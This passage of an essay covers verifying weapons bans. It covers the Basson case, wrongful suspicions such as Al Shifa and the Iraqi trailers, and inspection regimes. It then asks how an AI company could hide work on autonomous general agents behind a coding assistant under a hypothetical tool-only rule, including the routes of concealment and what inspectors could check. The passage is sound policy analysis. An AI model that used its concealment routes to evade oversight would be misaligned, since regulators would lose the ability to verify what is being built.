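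Before the committee could sentence him, Basson asked its members to step down. They refused, but in 2019 the High Court found that two of the three should have stepped down because they belonged to medical associations that had called for his removal from the profession. The Constitutional Court refused to hear the council's appeal in 2020, and Legalbrief reported that the council would have to start again. The council appointed a new committee in 2023. Basson was due to plead to the charges on 11 April 2025, but two days earlier he asked the High Court to stop the case permanently, according to Cape Argus (2025).

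Basson, by then 75, argued that the events were more than 40 years old and that the delay had harmed his defence. The court rejected this argument around the end of March 2026. Venter, in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson's request to halt disciplinary proceedings*, reports that the court found too little evidence of harm and left the decision on his case to the council. Four charges remained when Daily Maverick reported on the case that April. They concern producing drugs and tear gas on a large scale, loading tear gas into mortar bombs, providing substances to sedate prisoners during kidnappings, and providing cyanide capsules for soldiers. Basson was still practising as a cardiologist in Cape Town and would lose his licence if the new committee found him guilty.

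## False accusations and trade secrets

Once a government knows that a chicken-feed plant such as Al Hakam has hidden a weapons program, it has reason to suspect other feed plants, most of which are legitimate. The managers of a legitimate plant may find it hard to clear themselves, because Al Hakam could also show visitors real products and real customers. Between 1969 and 2003, governments acted on at least four such suspicions that were mistaken or remain unproven.

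### The American program that had ended

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and over the next few years the United States destroyed its agents and munitions in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Zilinskas recounts that Petrovsky later complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the army had left it.

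A better tour might not have helped, because the Soviet theory was that the Americans had moved the work to companies and universities, which would also have left the old laboratories empty. The Soviet Union would have had to search all biological research in the United States to disprove that theory.

The published evidence for the theory was thin. In 1970 an American army journal led with an article on weapons that would affect only particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union an article like that would almost always have meant official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers probably assumed the same of the American one. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited Pentagon budget documents as proof that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons", but the research they described dated from the 1960s, before Nixon's decision.

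The US government also supplied false evidence against itself. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon publicly promised to end the offensive program, they used a double agent for more than a year to tell Moscow that it was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

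The Soviet leadership decided to expand its own program in the same period, but Leitenberg doubts that the messages influenced the decision, based on interviews with former officials and senior weapons scientists. He also notes that the Central Committee papers contain no reference to the American messages, though this is weak evidence because the papers start in 1986, 15 years after the decision. Other possible motives included the scientists' wish for money and the military's habit of copying American technology. Zilinskas suggests that the supposed American program played a smaller role. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet program, probably used it to win over colleagues who thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary.

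Soviet intelligence never found the suspected American program in the two decades that followed. Alibek, who toured American sites in December 1991, later wrote that the trip convinced him there was none. The accusation did little harm to the companies and universities under suspicion, but it gave Soviet weapons scientists a reason to believe they were only keeping up with the United States.

### The baby-milk factory at Abu Ghraib

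In January 1991, during the Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed a factory at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Iraq said the factory had made infant formula, and showed the ruins to the CNN reporter Peter Arnett. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States was sure it was a biological weapons facility. American officials cited guards, a fence and camouflage paint as evidence.

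These were weak signs in a country that had spent most of the previous decade at war and had reason to camouflage ordinary factories. A French company had built the plant, and dairy technicians from New Zealand who had visited before the war said it processed milk. Their testimony should have made anyone who thought the milk production was made up less confident, though it did not rule out a later diversion, since Al Dawrah was also a foreign-built plant with a real product.

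When Iraq named its biological weapons sites in 1995, it did not include the milk factory, and UN inspectors never connected the factory with the program. The coalition had not bombed Al Hakam because it did not know what the site was. Some of Al Hakam's fermenters had come from a veterinary laboratory at Abu Ghraib, so an accurate but vague report of biological equipment in the district could have led planners to the wrong building. There is no public evidence that this happened.

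### Al Shifa

Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, killing 224 people. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at a training camp in Afghanistan and at Al Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and had been producing an essential ingredient of nerve gas.

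Rohin Sharma traces the evidence against the Al Shifa plant in a 2021 article in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*. In 1997 an informant of unknown reliability told the CIA that the plant might be making chemical weapons, citing its high fences and strict security. The CIA sent an officer to collect soil, and a laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The amount was about two and a half times what chemists call a trace. Bin Laden had also given money to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which the CIA believed included Al Shifa.

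Each piece of evidence against the plant had a gap. The officer had taken the soil about 20 metres outside the plant, although the CIA at first reported that it came from the grounds. The link to bin Laden was through a state corporation, and he had left Sudan in 1996. On 24 July 1998, two weeks before the embassy bombings, a CIA report recommended collecting more soil and more satellite photographs. It also noted that the plant no longer showed signs of heavy security.

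After the bombings there was no time to collect more soil. Clinton's advisers wanted to strike in two countries because al-Qaeda had done so, and they kept the planning group small to prevent leaks. They did not consult the State Department's intelligence bureau, and the CIA's own specialists in weapons of mass destruction heard about the target only the day before. Sharma reports that the bureau and the specialists both had serious doubts. George Tenet, the CIA director, told the group that there were gaps in the link to bin Laden. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what they would say if they spared the plant and somebody then released nerve gas in the New York subway. The question was fair, but Berger, who did not know that the plant made medicine, apparently did not consider how they would justify the strike if it made nothing else.

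People who knew the building came forward within days. Its Italian supplier said he could go anywhere during visits in February and May 1998 and had seen neither the equipment nor the space needed for chemical weapons. A British engineer who had worked there said it was not secret or heavily guarded. These accounts cannot rule out a small hidden store, but they contradict the informant's claims about the security that had made him suspicious.

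The soil result also looks doubtful. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes tests that the factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned on samples from the ruins. The laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% of it after five days. EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, which probably lasts for years. (British scientists found a very similar compound in a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a nerve gas attack.) None of the samples from Al Shifa contained either substance. Idris was paying for the tests and had an interest in the result, but a plant that had handled much EMPTA should have left some EMPA behind. The CIA reportedly analysed its own sample a month after collecting it, when little EMPTA should have remained unless something had slowed the decay.

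Two former members of Clinton's National Security Council staff defended the strike in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that the CIA found no commercial use of EMPTA worldwide and could not explain the quantity in the soil except by VX production. Sharma reports that a spokesman for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said EMPTA could have legitimate uses, such as making fungicide. The CIA's finding on commercial use and the spokesman's statement may both be true, since a chemical could have a use that no company has adopted.

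The two former officials also cite Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, who testified in 2001 about a building in another part of Khartoum. On a visit there in 1993 or 1994, he had heard that people were trying to make chemical weapons. The officials concede that the United States may therefore have hit the wrong target, although they think it more likely that both sites were involved. Al-Fadl's information makes a Sudanese program more believable, but it is poor evidence against Al Shifa because it was second-hand and several years older than the soil sample.

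An international inspection might have settled the matter if it had taken place soon after the site was destroyed. Sudan asked for one, but the United States opposed it and refused to let an independent laboratory examine the soil. Human Rights Watch argued that the accusations against Sudan, some of which were years old and concerned other sites, deserved an international investigation. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty's inspectors had no right to inspect the site.

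Idris and his company then spent more than a decade in American courts. *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, describes their earlier suit for $50 million over the loss of the plant. The judges in that suit ruled that the owner of an enemy military target has no right to compensation. The CIA refused to pay or to retract the accusation, and a compensation bill failed in Congress. By 2010 the owners were no longer seeking money. They asked the court to declare that the government had broken international law by not compensating them and that officials had defamed them, and to order the government to retract its statements. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the accusation was true, holding that judges may not review the wisdom of a military strike. All the public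 evidence makes the accusation improbable, but no official body has cleared the plant.

### The Iraqi trailers

In February 2003 Powell, by then secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had built biological weapons factories on trailers and railway wagons to evade inspectors. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had managed one. After the invasion, Kurdish and American forces found two trailers in northern Iraq, each carrying a steel vessel, compressors, water tanks and gas cylinders.

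On 28 May 2003, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants*, in which they called the trailers the strongest evidence yet that Iraq had been hiding a biological program. The engineer had recognised one of the trailers in photographs. He had described a design with 18 pumps and plans for a newer one with four, but the trailer had three. The analysts attributed such differences to improvements in the design.

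Iraqi officials at Al Kindi, the military research establishment in Mosul that had owned the trailers, said the trailers made hydrogen for artillery units' weather balloons. The analysts agreed that this was chemically possible and called it a plausible "cover story". The first samples showed no biological agents or growth media. The analysts wrote that they had expected this because Iraq had probably cleaned the equipment.

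Iraq had told false stories and scrubbed fermenters before, so neither inference was absurd, and at Al Hakam both would have been right. But by this reasoning a good explanation and a clean sample were no evidence that the trailers were harmless, and it is hard to see what their owners could have shown to change the analysts' minds. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi trailers called strongest evidence of biological weapons*, an intelligence official uses a similar argument to dismiss the trailers' poor design, saying that the Iraqis had a reason to make biological agents inefficiently but "no motivation to inefficiently produce anything else".

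Nine technical experts had inspected the trailers on 25 and 26 May. They assessed what the equipment could do and left Iraq's intentions to others. Their report, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), lists features of a fermenter that the vessel lacked, including ways to stir the contents, sterilise the system and monitor growth. The gas system was the clearest mismatch, because one day of fermentation would have filled about 160 cylinders and the trailer held only five. The crew would have had to change all five every 45 minutes. The equipment was much better suited to a chemical reaction that released a single batch of gas. The gas compressor's housing also appeared to be explosion-proof, which is useful for hydrogen but unnecessary for fermentation. The experts warned that making hydrogen on the trailer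 would be dangerous, but concluded that the trailer could not serve as a biological production plant as it stood.

The experts sent a summary to Washington on 27 May, the day before the two agencies published. On 29 May President Bush announced that the United States had found the weapons of mass destruction. Warrick revealed years later, in *Bush's WMD claim belied report*, that the experts had been unanimous and that officials had stamped their report secret and shelved it. A Defense Intelligence Agency spokesman denied that anyone had suppressed the report and said that the Iraq Survey Group had used its findings. Two military teams had earlier judged the trailers to be weapons plants, so Washington had conflicting advice but published only one side.

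In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Al Kindi had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen. The group had the contract, test records and complaints from the Republican Guard that the system was too bulky. The vessel contained aluminium hydroxide, a by-product of the hydrogen process described in Al Kindi's papers. Al Kindi had also listed a "production station" for hydrogen gas in its declaration of December 2002, before anyone had accused it. The CIA had considered the trailers suspicious partly because it believed Iraq had never declared the equipment to the United Nations.

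A seed company also came under suspicion. The engineer had said that the mobile plants operated under cover of a project to clean and treat seed, and the Iraq Survey Group found that this project was real. Investigators visited one seed plant six times to look for large doors he had described at the ends of a building. They found continuous sheet metal and, outside it, walls that would have blocked any trailer. None of the more than 60 people they interviewed confirmed his account, and the group came to regard his reliability as "highly questionable". The investigators noted that they might still have missed an alteration, because the company had made other changes to the building.

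### Why most alarms would be false

Even a careful government would make mistakes like these, because covers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, a country has 1,000 biological plants and five are covers. A screening test flags 80% of the covers and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate plants.

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Honest plants | 995 | About 50 | About 945 |

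The test flags about 54 of the 1,000 plants, but only four of those are covers. More than nine in ten flagged plants are therefore legitimate, even though the test correctly clears 95% of legitimate plants. The test is still useful because it narrows the search from 1,000 plants to 54, but a flag justifies only a closer look.

A second test of the same quality, applied to the 54, would leave about three covers and two or three honest plants, but only if the two tests fail for different reasons. The engineer's identification of the trailer from photographs depended on his honesty, just as the first piece of evidence did, so it was not a separate test. The nine experts did provide a separate test, because their result did not depend on him.

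For a plant on the list, a second test usually means letting inspectors in, and they may see how an honest company makes its product.

### VEREX and the draft protocol

The members of the BWC began to consider inspections seriously after the Gulf War. In 1991 they appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific and technical side of verification. By September 1993 the group had assessed 21 possible measures. Some could be done without entering a site, such as reading scientific publications, comparing declarations and taking satellite photographs. Others took place on site, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations of staff and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts considered whether each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work and how it might affect commercial secrets and scientific research.

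They concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that combinations could increase confidence. The Iraqi case supports this, since neither the growth-media figures nor the design of Al Hakam was enough without the other. In 1994 the member states set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch wrote in its review of 1998 that the group was to submit a draft to the convention's next review conference, possibly in 2001.

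The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a full draft in March 2001. States would have declared their biodefence programs, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of them each year to check the declarations. A state that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation with stronger powers than these visits. On the random visits, the host would largely have decided what the visitors saw.

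Drug and biotechnology companies feared even these visits. A firm may spend years developing the strain of microbe that makes its product, along with the nutrients and conditions in which it grows best. A thief could grow more of the strain from a few stolen cells, whereas someone who stole a sample of a chemical would still have to work out how to make it. Companies also worried about their reputations, since investors and neighbours might take a random visit by weapons inspectors as an accusation. PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, opposed routine visits but was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions, with safeguards.

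Supporters of the protocol answered that drug companies already admit government inspectors who check the safety of medicines. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a national regulator's staff answer to that country's courts and the company needs their approval to sell its product. An international team might include citizens of a country with competing firms, and an honest company would gain nothing from the visit except being cleared of a suspicion it may never have faced. Britain and several other countries held trial inspections at commercial sites and reported that hosts could protect their secrets, but the visiting teams were friendly, so the trials did not test how hosts would manage with a hostile team.

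On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with further changes. He argued that the draft would do little to expose cheating and would endanger the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. That September *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government maintained that the work was defensive and lawful, but a foreign inspector who came across the factory would have found it hard to tell whether that was true.

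The two American objections were hard to satisfy together, because giving inspectors more access would have made cheating harder but exposed more secrets. Defenders of the draft said it did not need to catch every violator, because a state with a hidden program would have had to make false declarations and keep them consistent from one visit to the next. Iraq was in that position by 1995, but it was also under sanctions, and the draft protocol had no comparable threat behind it.

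At the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. When it resumed, the members settled for annual discussions.

### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses both false accusations and trade secrets. The chemical industry helped design its routine inspections of declared chemical plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

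Inside the site, the host may use managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether particular forbidden chemicals are present, so the inspectors do not learn what else the samples contain. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. Whenever it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is lawful.

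An honest chemical plant could benefit from inspections that protect its trade secrets. If Sudan had been a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, inspectors could have tested Al Shifa for EMPTA and its breakdown product without learning how the company made its medicines. Their report would have been more credible than tests the owner paid for, and they could have completed it before the US missile strike.

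The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them through the perimeter. In that time it can remove documents and coach its staff, though chemical residues may survive. Managed access also gives a guilty host an acceptable reason to keep inspectors out of some areas. In 1991, Soviet officials cited quarantine when they kept visitors out of the plague laboratories at Obolensk, and an honest laboratory might have done the same. Inspectors can then only judge whether the host's alternative proof is adequate, and they may leave without knowing whether the host is guilty.

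The procedure also depends on a state's willingness to use it, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal its intelligence or face a challenge in return. Sudan, which joined the convention in 1999, shows how reluctant governments are. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* reports that in July 2026 the United States repeated to the OPCW's Executive Council its accusation that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024. According to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026), several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step that lets the accused government answer in writing.

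Managed access would be harder to apply in biology. A chemical inspector can often learn a lot from a yes-or-no test for a forbidden substance. Under the BWC, a vaccine company may lawfully hold anthrax bacteria, so an inspector also needs to know how much of the bacteria the company has grown and why. That information may be in the production records the company most wants to protect. The host could show inspectors the total quantities of growth media and product while covering the recipes. Those totals would have been enough to expose the gap in Iraq's accounts, but not to expose a small laboratory like Roodeplaat.

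### The talks since 2022

The BWC's members took up verification again in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose subjects include compliance and verification. The group is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due no later than 2027. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. The proposal marked a change in tone, as the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. The members had not agreed on a system by August 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported that they were still negotiating over compliance and verification.

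AI could most easily help with the VEREX measures that don't require on-site access, such as comparing publications, trade records, declarations and satellite images across thousands of sites. A system that read more records could find mismatches that human analysts would miss. But it would also examine many more legitimate plants, so even a low error rate could produce a long list of false alarms. Someone would still have to visit the plants on the list, and the members have not agreed on who may do that or what companies may keep hidden from visitors.

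## Could a coding assistant hide work on autonomous agents?

There is no public evidence that any company secretly develops autonomous general agents behind a coding product. In December 2026 a company would have had little reason to, since no government had adopted a tool-only rule and developers were openly selling coding products as agents. Iraq, by contrast, needed a feed business at Al Hakam as cover because the Security Council had ordered it to disarm.

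The case is therefore hypothetical. Suppose a government adopts a tool-only rule, and a company declares that its staff, code and computers are for a coding assistant or office automation software. An inspector deciding whether some of them are really for a forbidden agent needs to know where a tool ends and an agent begins. The products of 2026 make this hard to say.

### Coding products that are already agents

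Older coding assistants suggest a few lines of code and wait for the programmer to accept them. A coding agent takes a goal, such as fixing a bug, then reads and edits the files, runs the program, and tries again if it fails. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes researchers who use such agents all day, often several at once. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

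METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the usual measure of how much an agent can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length here is the time a human expert needs, so it measures difficulty. The longest time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released two and a half months apart (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model.

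METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

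Agents run unattended for much shorter periods. The Decoder reports from an Anthropic study that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. In January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes; the previous October, that threshold was under 25 minutes. In a text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic contrasts a similar figure of 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic concludes that the models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Part of the gap is only apparent, since METR notes that agents usually work several times faster than people, so a 42-minute run may cover work that would take a person a few hours.

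Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help.

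A regulator could base a limit on any of these measures, and the same product might pass under one and fail under another. Claude Code in early 2026 would look like a tool that people checked constantly if the rule counted unattended minutes, but much more like an agent if the rule measured the difficulty of the work.

A limit in hours of human work, similar to the emission-style caps some writers propose, would also be harder to set than it sounds. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

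The commentator Ramez Naam doubts that the benchmark describes real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths are 33 times longer than what agents manage at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. METR would expect some gap, since it designs its tasks to be self-contained and easy to score, and agents do worse on messier ones. But an inspector who relied on the benchmark alone could badly overestimate what a company's agent does in practice.

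The rule's other condition is range, and the products of early 2026 looked narrower in that respect. The Anthropic study found that people used agents heavily in software development and very little elsewhere. But customers' usage can change without any change to the model. A company could sell a capable general agent as a coding tool simply because programmers were the first willing to pay for it.

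### What a coding product and a general agent both need

The inspector would compare the company's resources with its declared product, as UNMOVIC learned to do with single-cell protein. But a coding or automation product needs most of what a general agent needs.

| Resource | What the declared product needs | What would need further explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Programming problems with automatic checks | Tasks in fields where the company sells nothing |
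| Tool access | Files, a command line, a browser | Authority to spend money or open accounts unsupervised |
| Memory | The customer's code and earlier attempts | Goals that carry over between unrelated projects |
| Long-task tests | Work as long as customers assign | Much longer tasks, with the results used for training |
| Computing power | Training, customer service, staff use | Large training runs with no matching product |
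| Staff | Programmers and machine-learning researchers | Experts who write or grade work in unrelated fields |
| User data | Records of coding sessions | Records of other work, collected for training |

Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards the successes. Programming suits this method because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A developer of general agents would use the same method and much of the same software but add tasks such as closing a firm's accounts or negotiating with a supplier. A company that sells only a coding assistant would have no obvious commercial reason to train its model on a thousand bookkeeping exercises.

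Training tasks for autonomous agents would fit the business of a company that sells office automation, so automation software is much better cover than a coding assistant, just as biotechnology in general was better cover than chicken feed. An inspector could narrow the problem by insisting that the company declare which jobs its product does and for whom. The declaration would have to be as specific as "matches invoices to payments", because "automates business processes" would justify almost any training task.

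In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that a treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model cannot do AI research. A coding assistant could hardly serve as cover under that rule, because building a good one would probably break it.

Tool access and memory are less useful to an inspector looking for hidden work on autonomous agents. A command line lets an agent do almost anything a person can do on that computer, so a coding product already has very general access. Permissions differ more clearly, since a coding agent seldom needs to open a bank account. Coding agents also need memory. METR's typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

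Long-task tests look more incriminating, because customers in early 2026 rarely left an agent alone for an hour. But a company might be testing in preparation for its next product, and a tool-only rule would also require it to show that its product stayed below the limit. The tests would then have a lawful defensive explanation, like the one Problem 5 gave Biopreparat's institutes. An inspector would have to find out what the company did after a high score. A company checking for compliance would restrict the model, while one building agents would train the next model on the successful attempts.

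These tests also take a lot of work. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about a thousand runs in all, and people review suspicious successes for cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in one set of results, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A company that seriously tested its agent on long tasks would therefore have reviewers who knew what the agent had attempted.

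Heavy use of agents inside a company would not be suspicious by itself. OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents by mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000. An inspector would learn more from large training runs, provided the company could be required to account for them.

The staff overlap almost completely, since the people who improve a coding agent have the skills to build a general one. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the most capable AI systems. Hiring specialists from outside software would be a more distinctive sign of work on general agents. METR hires skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security experts to time its tasks. A developer of general agents would probably also need accountants, lawyers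 or salespeople to write tasks and grade the results, and it would have contracts and invoices for their work.

A coding assistant's honest customers could supply a forbidden project with training data as well as cover, which has no parallel in the weapons cases. The farmers who bought Al Hakam's pesticide gave the weapons program nothing it could use, but customers of a coding product produce detailed records of how people plan, correct and finish long pieces of work. To study how people use Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using methods designed to protect their privacy. The same kind of records could help train a more general agent, if the vendor's agreements with its customers allowed it.

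### Whether coding skill carries over to other work

If training on code made a model better at everything else, a company could produce a general agent while honestly trying to build a coding tool. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with some carry-over but does not establish how much.

METR measured time horizons in several fields besides software and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The leading models' benchmark scores are closer together across fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable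 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Neither model is a coding specialist that performs poorly elsewhere.

Both findings are correlations. Developers train the same model on code, mathematics and ordinary text, and they also make their models larger, so abilities could rise together even if training on code did not improve the others. A better test than METR's comparison or Lee's would use two otherwise identical models, one trained on much less code than the other.

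The evidence that some abilities lag behind is firmer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can check the answers automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

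Agents' performance is uneven even within AI research. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An agent could therefore be good enough to monitor an experiment overnight but unable to write some of the software the experiment depended on.

Whether a cover would be useful partly depends on how much coding skill carries over to other tasks. If most of it does, the declared product will eventually cross the line, and inspectors would need to test that product because there may be no secret project to find. If little does, a company that wants a general agent must do extra work outside coding. That work would require specialists, tasks and tests that do not fit a coding assistant, and inspectors could look for these. The lag in judgment suggests that the extra work was still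 necessary in late 2026, but the models were already broad enough that an honest coding company might violate a strict rule by accident.

### Models the public has not seen

Anyone can test a released model by buying access to it. Unreleased models are harder to assess, and developers normally have some that are better than the models they sell.

METR compared the two in a report covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Metavert gives its estimates:

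| Reliability | Best public models | Best internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 12 hours | Probably 16 hours or more |
| 80% | About 1.5 hours | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

The 80% figures are more useful here because METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable at the time. They imply that internal models could do tasks two to nearly three times as long as public models could. If task length doubled every four months, as in METR's earlier trend, the lead was roughly four to six months. It could have been smaller, since METR's range for the public models extended to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

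In a later case, METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. For almost seven weeks, Anthropic and its outside testers knew about an advance that customers could not have measured.

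Finding a stronger model inside a company than the one it sells would not show that the company was breaking a tool-only rule, because honest developers also need time to test a model and prepare it for sale. An inspector would have to find out what the company had built the model to do and whether the company was preparing a bounded product from it.

Outsiders can learn much more when a company gives them access, but they may not be able to publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on more than eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and state its main conclusions. Managed access at a chemical plant involves a similar trade-off,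 but it can keep secrets from the inspectors as well as from readers.

### The three arrangements in an AI company

A small group inside a real product team might work on general agents while the rest improved the coding assistant. As at Vector, most employees could truthfully tell an inspector that nobody had told them about a forbidden program. The group's early experiments might also be hard to notice. About half of the innovations behind two prominent models needed so little computing power that Scher considers such work effectively undetectable.

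The group would find its work harder to hide later. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so the group would eventually need the company's main computers, which other teams also use and pay for. An inspector might then learn of a team whose results never reached the product. Honest companies have such teams too, because a lot of research fails, but an honest team should be able to say what it was trying to improve.

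A company could instead relabel an existing project as a product after the rule took effect, as Iraq did with Al Hakam. Honest companies would also rename projects then, because they would have to move their agent teams to permitted work, so a new name would not prove that a company was hiding anything. The inspector would need to know what else had changed, such as the team's targets and the tasks it trained its models on.

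An AI company would find it harder than Iraq did to invent a false history for a program. Iraq merely lacked documents to support its story about Al Hakam, whereas AI developers have published their aims for years, and OpenAI has given a date for its automated researcher. If a company claimed that the same team had only ever worked on a coding tool, an inspector could refute it with the company's own announcements. Inspectors could not do this with a company that had never published its plans.

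The rule would also have to deal with agents that companies had built lawfully before it existed. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing AI but would stop further advances. A tool-only rule with a similar exception would leave some fairly general agents in service. To recognise a new one, an inspector would need a good record of what the existing agents can do.

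Diversion would be the hardest arrangement to detect. A genuine product team would do forbidden work for a few weeks and then return to its product, much as Iraq briefly used the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah. The team would not need to put up a brick wall, since it would use the same computers and software for both jobs. A delay in the product's next update would be weak evidence, because software is often late. However, the team would have produced a trained model that somebody would presumably want to use.

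A coding company could also use its own product for the prohibited research. A coding agent can write and run AI experiments, whereas Al Hakam's chicken feed could not help anyone grow anthrax. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. OpenAI did this openly, but under a tool-only rule, a permitted assistant could do much of the work on a forbidden successor, and an inspector who counted only employees would underestimate the effort behind it.

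### Why a cover might work

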